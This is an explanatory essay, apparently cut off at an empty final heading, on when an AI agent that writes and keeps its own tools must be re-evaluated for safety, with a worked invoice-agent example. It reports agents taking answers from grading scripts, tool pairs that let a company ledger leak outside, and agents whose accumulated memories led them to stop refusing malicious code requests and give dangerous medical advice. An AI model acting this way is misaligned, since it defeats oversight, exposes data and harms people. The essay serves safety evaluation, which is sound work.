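# When a deployed AI agent that keeps acquiring new capabilities must be re-evaluated

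## How a deployed agent comes to differ from the one that was evaluated

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by repeatedly reading the task's state, choosing an action, running it and reading the result. Most actions use tools, which are pieces of code or stored procedures that the agent can call to get information or change something. Developers usually test an agent for safety before they deploy it, but some agents write new tools while they work and keep them. After a few months, such an agent may have many tools that its testers never saw.

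Re-evaluating a changed agent means producing new safety evidence for some of the claims its developer makes about it (partial re-evaluation) or all of them (full re-evaluation). Aircraft, nuclear plants, railways, factory machines and medical devices also change after approval, and each of these industries has had to decide how much change is allowed before the approval no longer holds. Agent developers have not settled this question yet, and their systems can change several times a day with no engineer involved.

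### How an agent writes a tool and keeps it

The model inside such an agent usually stays the same from month to month, but the harness grows. The harness is everything around the model that shapes the agent: its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and control code. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a named program that the agent can call and that stays available across tasks. A single call to a working tool replaces a procedure that the agent would otherwise have to reconstruct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill, which is closely related, as a reusable written procedure. It consists of an instruction document, conditions for its use, and often some supporting files, which may include scripts. The agent's tool store is its lasting collection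 of tools and skills.

*El Agente Forjador* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of coding agents for quantum chemistry and quantum dynamics that write, store and reuse tools. Given a task in plain language, such as finding the stable geometry of a methane molecule, an analysing agent reads the source code of the existing tools in a shared folder and drafts a specification for whatever is missing. Another agent writes the missing tool as a Python function, working in a separate folder so that a bad draft cannot damage the shared collection. It also writes its own tests and revises the code until they pass. A reviewer agent then reads the code and can send it back. The system copies the tool into the shared folder, and a further agent writes a script that calls the tools and solves the task. Finally, the system checks the finished report and runs another round if something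 is missing.

The cycle repeats with the next task, but the shared folder now contains tools from the first. If the task concerns a reaction energy of ethane, the analysing agent finds the methane tools, reuses them, and requests only the new ones that the thermochemistry needs. A later task on the acidity of acetic acid reuses all of these and adds more. The folders form a tree, and the agent opens only the branches relevant to its task, so a large collection stays searchable. Each stage runs in a fresh session, so the system carries information from one task to the next only in the files.

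The tool files can change again after they enter the folder. The agent that solves the task has write access to them and can repair one without going back to the tool-writing stage. In runs that began with an empty folder, the set-ups with Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edited or created tool files during more than 40% of their attempts. For the Claude models, the figure was between 1 and 6%.

A full folder of tools greatly improves the same model's performance. On the quantum dynamics tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 took 128.4 minutes on average when it had to write its tools first and 15.2 minutes when it already had them. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model in the comparison, rose from 65.7% to 82.2% on the chemistry tasks when given the folder. These results somewhat overstate the tools' benefit, because Claude Opus 4.6 had filled the folder while working through the same benchmark. Yang and colleagues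 avoided that overlap by testing on questions that had not been used to build the tools. Their model, Sonnet-5, answered questions over a collection of 4,180 tables with at most 30 steps per question. It scored 59.6 without self-made tools and 68.3 with them, with no retraining.

### Changes that last and changes that end with the task

Agents write many tools for temporary use. *CUAWright* (2026), which describes a system that gives an agent a local folder while it operates a computer, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one code file in 84.8% of the tasks in a computer-use benchmark. The model saved 776 code files in all and ran 192 of them more than once. If the operator clears the folder after each task, the agent starts the next task in the same state as when it was tested. An evaluation can also cover this kind of toolmaking if the testers let the agent write code, because the agent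 already had that ability when it was tested. But a tool that the agent keeps changes the starting point of every later task.

*PAST-Bench* (2026) describes two runs in which the result depended on whether the agent had saved a procedure from an earlier session. In both, the agent had to use that procedure to sort incoming reports of a computer failure. In the first run, the procedure existed only in the old transcript. The agent's instructions forbade it to invent one, so it produced nothing. In the second run, the agent had saved the procedure as a skill, with the condition that three or more people had reported the same cluster of machines within two hours. It searched its skills, loaded this one, and updated all three tickets correctly.

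Developers of working products make the same distinction. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a foreign-trade assistant in which the dialogue history belongs to one session, while the user's profile, long-term memory and skills persist. The system may improve only the persistent part; the model and the tools' code stay fixed. But a skill can name plugins, which the system attaches when the skill loads, so a few lines of saved text can change which tools the agent can use.

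In EvoAgent's released version, a skill changes only after the user has confirmed it. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, a general assistant that runs on the user's own server or in the cloud, is advertised by the company as growing more capable the longer it runs. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the manual for the agent's tool store, the agent saves a procedure when it has worked out a multi-step workflow, found a way past an error, or been corrected by the user. It does this without asking unless the user switches on a setting that holds every write for human approval.

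How much an agent writes and revises its own skills depends on the model it runs on. In *MerchantBench* (2026), where Hermes agents ran a simulated online shop, 17 of 24 runs ended with a skill the agent had written for running the shop. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one in each of its three runs and then patched them 9, 15 and 7 times, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote none. A skill library can also grow unevenly. In *TimeSage-EV*, Yao, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a skill library for recurring data analysis, and it wrote and reused most of its skills in the early periods.

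The store can also shrink, and entries can change while keeping their names. Nous Research's *Curator*, a manual for maintaining Hermes skills, describes a background process that archives skills after long disuse. A separate review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including those that people wrote by hand. Hermes records these changes in a ledger, but a change goes through even if the ledger entry fails. A sample status report in the manual lists 43 skills under automatic management and 112 outside it. Who wrote 34 of those 112 can no longer be determined from the records. An operator may therefore have trouble listing the differences between today's agent and the tested one.

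### What an evaluation tests and what a safety case adds

Before release, a developer picks one version of the agent and tests it. Testers check whether it can do particular dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack. They also try to provoke it into misbehaving (red-teaming) and test its safeguards. Every result applies to a particular model with particular tools and permissions, and that exact version is the baseline.

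A pile of results does not yet amount to a reason for thinking the agent safe enough. For that, several safety-critical industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, carry the method over to the most advanced AI systems and divide it into four parts:

- The objective is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In their sketch, the yearly probability that it causes an event with a thousand or more deaths has to stay below one in ten million.
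- The argument is the chain of claims from which the objective follows. They sketch an inability argument, on which the system could not cause the harm even if it tried, because it lacks the capabilities that the harm requires.
- The evidence consists of evaluation reports, red-team reports, expert consultations and whatever else supports the claims.
- The scope sets out the conditions under which all this holds: which system, which users, which safeguards, and which assumptions.

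The scope is hardest to maintain when an agent makes its own tools. Buhl and colleagues expect systems to improve after release, so their sketch includes a buffer that covers, among other things, a year of expected gains from better prompts and better code around the model. Once the system has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. A self-made tool is this kind of gain, so a generous buffer might cover quite a few of them. But somebody has to measure how much of the buffer is left, and there is no obvious time to do so when an agent adds tools on its own.

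*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues more broadly, from a safety engineering perspective, that writers on AI have mostly turned the safety case into a justification for release. In the industries that developed the safety case, engineers start it with the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. The criticism is a little hard on Buhl and colleagues, whose buffer does tie the case to later changes, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they briefly discuss the system's whole life. But it seems right for an agent with a growing tool store, because a safety case that isn't updated after release will soon stop matching the agent in use.

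Even on the day of release, an AI system's safety case is less solid than an aircraft's. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* concedes that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote the paper for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and they list how far evaluation results generalise among the open problems.

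### The argument for re-evaluation

The case for testing a changed agent again runs as follows.

1. Test results are evidence about the version that the testers examined.
2. The version in use is different.
3. The difference bears on something that the safety claim relied on.
4. So the old evidence no longer supports the claim.

The conclusion is only that the developer has lost a reason to believe the claim. The claim may still be true, and the agent has not necessarily become dangerous. Other claims about the same agent may still be supported, in which case a partial re-evaluation is enough.

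Premise 1 should be uncontroversial, as long as it is understood to allow that test results can be useful for other versions. Engineers routinely extend results to untested versions, but they need some reason beyond the results themselves to think that the two versions are alike in the respects that matter. Researchers respect the premise in their own experiments. Yang and colleagues, for example, froze the tool library before they measured anything, so that each score belongs to a specific version.

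Premise 2 is a factual claim, and it is usually true of an agent that keeps its tools. It can also be true for ordinary reasons, such as developers changing the agent after evaluating it. Zhang and colleagues state that the public release of EvoAgent includes several mechanisms they added after their evaluation, and that they did not measure how performance changes as memory and skills build up.

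Only premise 3 is in dispute. If any conceivable connection to the safety claim satisfies it, the developer must test again after every new file. If the connection must be proven, the developer would need the new evidence to find out whether it is necessary. Regulators of machinery and medical devices have written legal definitions of change to avoid this problem, but applying any definition still requires judgement about the particular case.

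A developer could reasonably argue that the old evidence still holds, because a self-made tool only packages steps that the agent could already take. Yang and colleagues remark that their agent is not blocked without its tools. On this view, testers who gave the agent a command line and enough time have already seen whatever it can do with such a tool.

One reply is that tests limit steps, time and money, so a finding that the agent could not do something often means that it could not do it within those limits. Tools matter most when the limits are tight. With 15 steps for each question, Sonnet-5 gained 21.7 points from its self-made tools on the same collection of tables. A tool that reduces the steps, time or money a task takes can therefore overturn such a finding without any change to the model. The second reply is that some tools come with a new permission, such as a password or an account,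 which no amount of extra time in the test would have supplied.

### The invoice agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. In January, evaluators test the agent with ten tools. By June, the agent has written forty more, which the company numbers in the order they were written.

The objective of the company's safety case is for the agent to process invoices without leaking data or losing money to fraud. The argument rests on three claims: company data cannot leave the company, a person reviews every payment, and the agent refuses fraudulent requests. As evidence for the first claim, the evaluators inspected the agent's ten tools and found none that could send a file outside the company. For the second, they have logs in which each payment waited for a person's click. For the third, they have a set of forged invoices that the agent rejected. The scope of the case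 is the January agent, with the ten tools and the permissions it had then.

Four of the forty new tools deserve attention.

| Self-made tool | What it does | Access it uses | Claim it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 7 | Summarises PDF documents | Documents the agent could already read | None that is obvious |
| Tool 18 (March) | Posts files to supplier websites | An account that staff granted | Data cannot leave |
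| Tool 23 (April) | Exports the ledger, the company's full record of its accounts | Read access that staff granted separately | Data cannot leave |
| Tool 31 | Groups 50 payments under one approval click | The existing approval step | A person reviews every payment |

Premise 3 looks false for tool 7. The agent could read these documents in January, and none of the three claims depended on how it read them.

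Tool 31 is harder to judge. A manager could say that nothing has changed, since a person still sees every payment before it is made. An evaluator could answer that in the January logs people looked at one payment at a time, and that nobody has tested whether they would spot one false invoice among fifty. They disagree about what "review" meant in the safety case, a term the company never defined in writing.

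In experiments, agents behaved less safely as they accumulated memories and tools. That is a reason to recheck the claim that this agent refuses fraudulent requests, even though none of the four tools directly concerns such refusals and the model is the same one that refused the forgeries in January.

Tools 18 and 23 both concern the claim about data. The staff who opened the account in March wanted the agent to upload order confirmations, and whoever granted read access in April wanted monthly reports. Each request was reasonable, and exporting the ledger leaks nothing if the export stays on the company's own machines. But with both tools, the agent can export the ledger and post it to an outside website, neither of which it could do in January.

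## When a new tool gives the agent a new capability

Tools 7 and 18 are both new, but only tool 18 lets the invoice agent do something it could not do in January. The number of new tools is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has changed since evaluators tested it. A better measure is the change in its capabilities, meaning the kinds of results it can bring about with its model, tools and permissions together. Safety claims, such as the claim that company data cannot leave the company, are about results, so a new tool threatens them only by changing which results the agent can produce, or how easily.

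### Four effects a tool can have

A new tool may do one or more of the following:

- save effort on something the agent could already do
- make a rare success reliable
- reach a result that was out of reach before
- alter a safeguard, which is a check or limit that a safety claim relies on

*CUAWright* gives an example of a tool that saved effort. An agent had to find a user's 2024 medical records among the files on a desktop. It wrote a tool that combined all the image files into one picture, then read them together. Without the tool, it could have reached the same result more slowly by opening the images one at a time.

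A tool can also make an agent more reliable without giving it a new ability. *ToolSmith* (2026) describes a system that generates tools for agents that search with both images and text. In one task, the agent had to identify a person in an image and then find the year of his donation. It could already do both steps, but it searched before identifying him and credited the donation to somebody else. A generated tool made it identify him first, and a single search then gave the right year.

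It is hard to tell whether a new tool has made a rare success reliable or made a new result possible. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 87 tasks with and without human-written skills, making three attempts with each of 18 combinations of model and harness, or 54 attempts per task in each condition. The skills raised the success rate from 1.9% to 94.4% on one task, and from zero to 81.5% on another, which involved detecting intruders in a network. Without skills, the two tasks differed by only one success in 54 attempts, which is too little to conclude that only the intrusion task shows a new capability. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, all 54 would still fail about one time in sixteen. A tester who reports that an agent cannot do a task should therefore also report the number of attempts.

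Tool 7 saves the invoice agent effort. Tools 18 and 23 each let it reach something new, in both cases because of the permission it was given. Tool 31 changes a safeguard. The agent can cause the same payments as it could in January, but the human review of them may be weaker.

### How much stored skills change success rates

In the SkillsBench experiments, human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and harness improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the average rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, which matters because developers test for cyberattack ability before release. One weaker model with skills (34.9%) outperformed a stronger one without them (32.7%). Evaluating a model without skills can therefore greatly understate what it can do with good ones.

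Agents did much worse with skills they wrote themselves. Li and colleagues had three of the combinations write their own skills before each task and then solve it with only those. Their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes it wrote skills instead of working on the task, and sometimes it wrote wrong instructions with confidence.

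This seems to conflict with the gains that Yang and colleagues found for self-made tools in data analysis. The results probably differ because their agent built its tools from questions it had already worked through. An agent that writes a tool after solving a problem can include what it learned, not only what it believed beforehand. Agents that keep tools from their daily work are closer to this case, so the poor results in SkillsBench are only weak evidence that such tools won't make them more capable.

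A tool may also do less in a large store than in a test where someone loads it deliberately. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the benefit of good skills drops substantially as conditions become more realistic and the agent has to pick them out for itself from a large collection. Evaluators who want to know what a tool makes possible should load it themselves, because the agent may well find it later.

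Tools can also make an agent worse. In SkillsBench, success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when the agents had skills. *ToolSmith* reports failures in which the agent found the correct answer but then trusted a generated tool's wrong output instead. Such failures matter for safety whenever a claim depends on the agent doing something well. For example, the invoice agent has to recognise a forgery to refuse a fraudulent request.

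A skill's effect also can't be predicted from its text alone, because it depends on the model and harness. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same skills to nine combinations of model and harness. All nine improved on average, by 4.60 to 19.54 points, but on 32 of the 87 tasks the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. On a task that involved scheduling blocks of exams, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in all three attempts without skills. With skills that recommended a more demanding mathematical method, it ran out of time in all three. GPT-5.5, in the same harness and with the same skills, passed all three, in one case by abandoning the recommended method when it stalled. A company that replaces the model can therefore change the effect of its tools even if it leaves the tool store alone.

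### The objection that the agent could already do it

According to the earlier objection, a self-made tool only packages steps the agent could already take. On this view, if the evaluators let the invoice agent write code in January, its forty new tools add nothing the tested agent couldn't do, and only a new model or a new permission counts as a change.

The best evidence for this view comes from a Microsoft paper, *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026). It tested agents that had a shell, a command line where they can run any code, on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 in banking, consulting and law. In one condition, the agents also had a persistent folder and were encouraged to write reusable tools and keep them there. This made no detectable difference to average scores, which changed by −1.6 points on the software company tasks (95% confidence interval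 −3.6 to +0.3) and by −0.2 points on the professional ones (−2.4 to +2.0).

The agents ran at least 83% of the tools they had written and, depending on the model and the set of tasks, reused between 44% and 100% of their tools in a later task. But the most popular tools extracted text from documents or wrapped the commands for a chat or file-storage service, and the agents could write such code again whenever they needed it. Reused tools were also no more reliable than new code. With GPT-5.5 on the professional tasks, 80.1% of calls to reused tools succeeded, compared with 86.2% for new code, although most of that gap came from calls with invalid arguments.

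*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) similarly reports that access to tools did not consistently widen the set of problems solved by agents that reason about images, or reliably reduce the amount of text they generated.

An operator who looks only at the tasks where the agent used a tool can also easily overrate the tool. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra on 240 logic and medical-calculation problems, once with a relevant written skill and once without. The model solved 227 problems with the skill and 211 without it. It solved 204 both times, 23 only with the skill and 7 only without it, and failed 6 both times. Someone who saw only the runs with the skill would credit it with 227 successes, but at most 23 of them depended on it. To find out whether a tool added a capability, an operator therefore has to run the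 same tasks without it.

The objection is therefore strong for tools that repackage ordinary code, but it is weaker where the old finding was that the agent could not do something within the limits of the test.

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) measures how much capability those limits can hide. GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot through 200 tasks, either by calling one tool at a time or by writing short programs that carried out many actions together. It succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with single calls and 94.0% with programs. With single calls, 25 of the 34 failures came from using up the allowed number of model calls, compared with 7 failures with programs. On tasks it solved under every set-up compared, the agent averaged 19.9 model calls with single calls and 7.4 with programs, which also used about a fifth as much input text. The agent wrote these programs on the spot and did not store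 them, but a stored tool also packs many actions into one call.

The effect grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the rest. Its chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a tool does 16 of those steps in a single call that is also right 95% of the time, five steps remain and the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 100 steps, the agent would finish about once in 170 attempts. If tools cut those 100 steps to 25, it would finish more than one time in four. A tester who tried the 100-step task ten times before the tools were added would probably have seen ten failures and concluded that the agent couldn't do it. Real steps are not independent, and agents can notice and repair mistakes, so these numbers exaggerate the effect. But tools that only save effort on each part of a long task can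 still make the agent able to complete the whole task.

A tool can also hold knowledge that the agent lacked when it was tested. Li and colleagues found that the most helpful skills in their benchmark contained scripts with well-chosen settings, quirks of particular data sources, and exact file format requirements. An agent picks up such details while working. The January agent might have been able to write an uploader but still have failed because it didn't know how a supplier's website behaves.

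What an agent can do also depends on what it can access. While developing their experiment, Mak and colleagues caught agents with a shell taking answers from the grading scripts in a public repository, and stopped this by blocking network access to the repository. The agents' ability to write code did not change, but they could no longer get the answers. Conversely, granting an account lets an agent reach more, as happened with tools 18 and 23.

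The objection therefore holds only if the evaluators let the agent write and run code, under limits at least as generous as those in use, and the tool doesn't depend on access or knowledge that the agent lacked during the evaluation. The requirement about code matters most. In the Microsoft experiment, agents with a shell scored 24.6 points higher on the software company tasks than agents with only a fixed list of tools, and 6.2 points higher on the professional tasks. If the January evaluators gave the invoice agent its ten tools and no way to run code, they did not test an agent that makes tools, and the objection fails.

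### Combinations and the closure of a set of capabilities

Tools 18 and 23 are worrying mainly because the agent has both. Rules of the form "A and B together give C" help with such cases. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the agent can reach from that set by applying these rules repeatedly.

The closure, written cl(*A*), is computed in rounds, starting with the set *A* of capabilities that the agent has directly. Each round adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all in the current set. When a round adds nothing, the process stops, and the current set is the closure.

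For the invoice agent, two rules are enough:

1. Reading the ledger and writing a file together give a ledger file.
2. A ledger file and posting files to an outside website together let the ledger leave the company.

| Date | What the agent can do directly | What the rules add | Can the ledger leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Write a file | Nothing | No |
| March, with tool 18 | Write a file; post files outside | Nothing | No |
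| April, with tool 23 as well | Write a file; post files outside; read the ledger | A ledger file, and then the ledger outside the company | Yes |

If the agent had tool 23 but not tool 18, the rules would lead only to a ledger file on the company's own machines. Each tool alone is harmless in the sense that it can't send the ledger outside. Tool 18 alone does contradict the evaluators' finding that no tool could send a file outside. But the company might accept that for order confirmations and still require the ledger to stay inside, so in this example only sending the ledger outside is forbidden.

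*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe although their union is not. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*, *v* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden and the single rule is that *u* and *v* together give *f*. The sets {*u*} and {*v*} are each their own closure, so both are safe. The closure of {*u*, *v*} also contains *f*, so their union is unsafe.

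The problem arises only from rules with more than one condition. If every rule had just one, one of the parts could already reach anything the combined set could. Spera applies the theorem to two agents working together, but it holds equally for one agent's old and new tools.

This result shows that checking tools one at a time cannot guarantee the safety of the whole store, however careful each check is. The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied the same phenomenon for decades. Rules with several conditions are also common in practice. Using an automated method, Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public datasets. These were ordinary dependencies between tools, not dangerous ones.

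Spera's algorithm can update the closure after each new capability without recomputing it from the beginning. For each rule, it keeps a count of the conditions that are still missing. When the agent gains a capability, the algorithm lowers the count for every rule that needs it. When a count reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's result to the closure and processes it as another new capability. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* conditions per rule, a full run takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*.

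When the agent gains a capability later, the algorithm can continue from the old counters. After March, each of the invoice agent's two rules is missing one condition. In April the agent gains the ability to read the ledger, which completes the first rule and produces a ledger file. That file completes the second rule, and the algorithm reports that the ledger can leave. Spera also covers newly discovered rules. If the agent already meets a new rule's conditions, the algorithm adds the rule's result and continues; otherwise the closure does not change.

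The algorithm's main weakness is that it depends on people to know the rules and write them down. It finds the leak only because someone has recorded that posting a ledger file puts the ledger outside the company. Spera lists learning such rules from records of agents' behaviour as an open problem. This is harder when an agent writes its own tools, because a new tool may need a rule that nobody has thought of.

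The rules also only add results, so the model cannot represent the danger of deleting a tool that was itself a check. Tool 31 fits the model badly for a similar reason, since the agent can make the same payments as before and only the quality of the review has changed. Someone could add "a payment without careful review" as a forbidden result, but they would first have to notice that batching leads to it.

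*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes another risk that a list of combined capabilities leaves out. One skill's output can make a later action seem more trustworthy. For example, a harmless-looking security report can make a risky step seem approved. The agent could take that step without the report, but the report makes it more likely to do so.

### How often harmless tools combine badly

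A store of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The invoice agent's ten tools in January made 45 pairs, and its fifty tools in June make 1,225, so the evaluators could not have examined 1,180 of them in January. The fifty tools also form 19,600 groups of three. Computing a closure doesn't require going through all these groups, but a person trying to think of the rules may have to consider many of them.

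In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how many pairs of skills in a public collection are dangerous. Their system, SkillReact, scanned the text and code of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a registry of shared agent skills. It looked for signs of eight basic abilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or handling passwords, and compared the results with ten forbidden combinations. One of these combinations is reading files and sending data out, which is more or less what tools 18 and 23 do together.

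Of the 1,520 skills, 651 matched no forbidden combination on their own. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25%. The combination of reading files and sending data out accounted for 71.6% of the flagged pairs.

Most of the flags were false alarms. A phrase like "no API keys needed" could be enough for the scanner to label a skill as handling passwords. To correct for this, the researchers sampled 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination, had two language models label each one, and had a person make the final decision. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). That would be about 4% of all pairs, assuming that when a pair matches several combinations, the matches are all real or all false. The estimate could be off by more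 than the interval suggests, because there was only one human auditor, who saw the models' labels before deciding.

If these rates held for the invoice agent's 1,225 pairs, a scanner would flag about 270 of them, and about 50 of those would be real. The rates may well not hold, because one agent's tools for one job differ from a public collection of tools. Even so, a person could probably check the flagged pairs in a few days and find some real ones.

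Wang and colleagues also propose an automatic check that runs when someone installs a skill. It pools the new skill's abilities with those of all the skills already installed, and warns if the new skill completes a forbidden combination. The check takes less than a millisecond on their collection of skills.

The invoice agent shows how much the check depends on its categories. The agent could already read files in January, so tool 18 would trigger the warning in March by adding the ability to send data out. Tool 23 would not trigger it in April, even though it gave the agent access to the ledger, because the agent already had both "reads files" and "sends data". A second mode, which lists risky pairs, might still catch tools 18 and 23, but a company would do better to give the ledger its own category.

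### Whether the agent acts on a dangerous combination

A dangerous combination of skills does no harm until the agent uses it. In a test by Wang and colleagues, installing such a combination did not make models more willing to download a script and run it. They asked six models outright to do this, three times under each condition, and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that supplied the abilities for the attack, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair.

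The outcome depended on the model. In separate trials of the same request, with real tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the script in all nine attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight attempts and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

The comparison of installed skills was small, and it recorded only the six models' written replies because they had no tools to run. It also tested an explicit request, which a model can recognise as suspicious and refuse. Skills may have more influence when nobody asks for anything harmful. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that 50 of 151 previously safe runs became unsafe after harmless skills were added. The next section discusses this kind of effect.

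The finding about models offers limited reassurance about the invoice agent. The claim that data *cannot* leave was based on an inspection of the tools, which no longer supports it now that the agent has tools 18 and 23, even if the model would refuse every request to send the ledger out. The company could claim instead that the agent *will not* send it, but it would need different evidence.

In *Runaway Reaction* (October 2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested 560 pairs of skills chosen from 4,000 public ones, with 70 pairs for each of eight harmful outcomes, such as password theft. About 98% of the chosen skills passed a security scan individually. The researchers ran each pair in an isolated environment and counted a trial as harmful only if the outcome occurred there, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

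When the prompt hinted at how to connect the two skills, unmodified pairs caused harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. These rates reflect deliberate attempts to produce harm, since the researchers chose pairs that suited the harmful outcomes and wrote the prompts to help the agent reach them.

Another comparison, closer to a store that grows without any plan, used a prompt that described only a harmless task. The chosen pairs caused harm in 17.0% of trials and randomly selected pairs in 3.1%. The rate for an agent's own tools is probably somewhere in between. The agent wrote tools 18 and 23 for the same accounts department, so they are more likely to work together than two random skills from a public market, though nobody picked them in order to steal the ledger. Neither SkillReact nor *Runaway Reaction* tested tools that one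 agent had written for itself.

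## How safety behaviour changes as an agent keeps memories and tools

A tool that an agent writes for itself can do harm on its own if the agent wrote it badly. The memories and tools an agent keeps can also change its behaviour, for example by making it less likely to refuse a harmful request. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for both effects in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call it misevolution when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended and harmful results. Unless noted otherwise, no attacker interfered with what the agents learned in the experiments below, although many of the later tests involved harmful requests or dangerous files.

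### Flaws in self-made tools

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks, each built around one type of security flaw. The first task in a pair was harmless, and the agent could write a tool for it and keep the tool. The second task was similar but risky. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive into a given folder, then unpack another archive that might contain a file whose name pointed to one of the computer's system files. A tool that didn't check file names before writing could overwrite that system file. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged from the record of each second task whether the agent had acted unsafely.

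The eight models acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the pairs, or 65.5% on average. (The paper's introduction says "over 76%", but the highest value in its table is 76%, for GPT-4o.) In 34.5% of all pairs the tool itself had a flaw, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool without a check that the situation required. A single pair changes a model's rate by four percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the results, was also one of the models tested and had the lowest unsafe rate.

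*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on eleven newer models, again with 25 pairs and the same judge. Unsafe rates ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, with a mean of 43%. Newer models therefore seem to do better, though still not well. The two teams share several members, so this was not an independent replication.

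The experiment also lacks a proper comparison. Liu and colleagues report an unsafe rate of zero for every model before it could keep tools. But they count a case as unsafe only if the agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent with an empty store scores zero whatever it does. An agent that wrote new code each time might well make the same mistakes. The results show that agents often keep flawed tools or use tools carelessly, but they don't show that keeping tools makes their code worse.

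An agent that keeps a flawed tool repeats the mistake whenever it reuses the tool, sometimes on data the tool was never meant for. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the same tool on medical data and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

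Published skills have flaws too. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined skills of the kind people share through public registries, which do not require a security review. It covered about 31,000 skills and found 26.1% of them vulnerable, according to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the field. *TRUSS* (2026) lists data theft and privilege escalation, where a program gains permissions it should not have, among the most common problems. Shao and colleagues found a higher rate of flawed tools in their experiment, but they had chosen each task to invite a particular flaw.

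These findings suggest that tool 7, the PDF summariser, may affect the invoice agent's safety claims after all. It opens files that outsiders send in, and nobody has checked what it does with a malicious one.

### Refusals after memories accumulate

Shao and colleagues also tested whether an agent's behaviour gets worse when only the material around its model changes. In one experiment, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a set of real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with those strategies available to it.

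A second memory experiment used 40 scenarios in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent received a record of past actions and their ratings, then a new request for which the best-rated kind of action was wrong. In one medical scenario, reassurance had earned the best ratings, and the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply.

In the workflow experiment, a search program tried different sequences of model calls that an agent could use to answer ordinary programming problems. The best sequence generated three answers and picked one. The picking step in this harmless-looking sequence tended to pick detailed answers, which can do more damage when the request is for malicious code.

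| Experiment | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding memory | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. In the workflow experiment, it instead told the picking step to consider safety. The warning restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals in the coding and workflow experiments. The loss of refusals also somewhat overstates the harm, because the coding agent still failed to carry out more than half of the malicious requests it had stopped refusing. It carried out 20.6% of all malicious requests after the memory rounds, up from 0.6%.

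Liu and colleagues repeated the test with past ratings on their eleven newer models. In customer service, ten of the eleven gave unsafe answers at least 90% of the time with the memory, but only one model gave any without it. The sales cases are weaker evidence, because ten models already gave unsafe answers 40% to 80% of the time without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in the 40 cases, with or without memory, but it was unsafe in 40% of pairs in the tool experiment. A good result on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of safety on the others.

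### Whether harmless experience is enough

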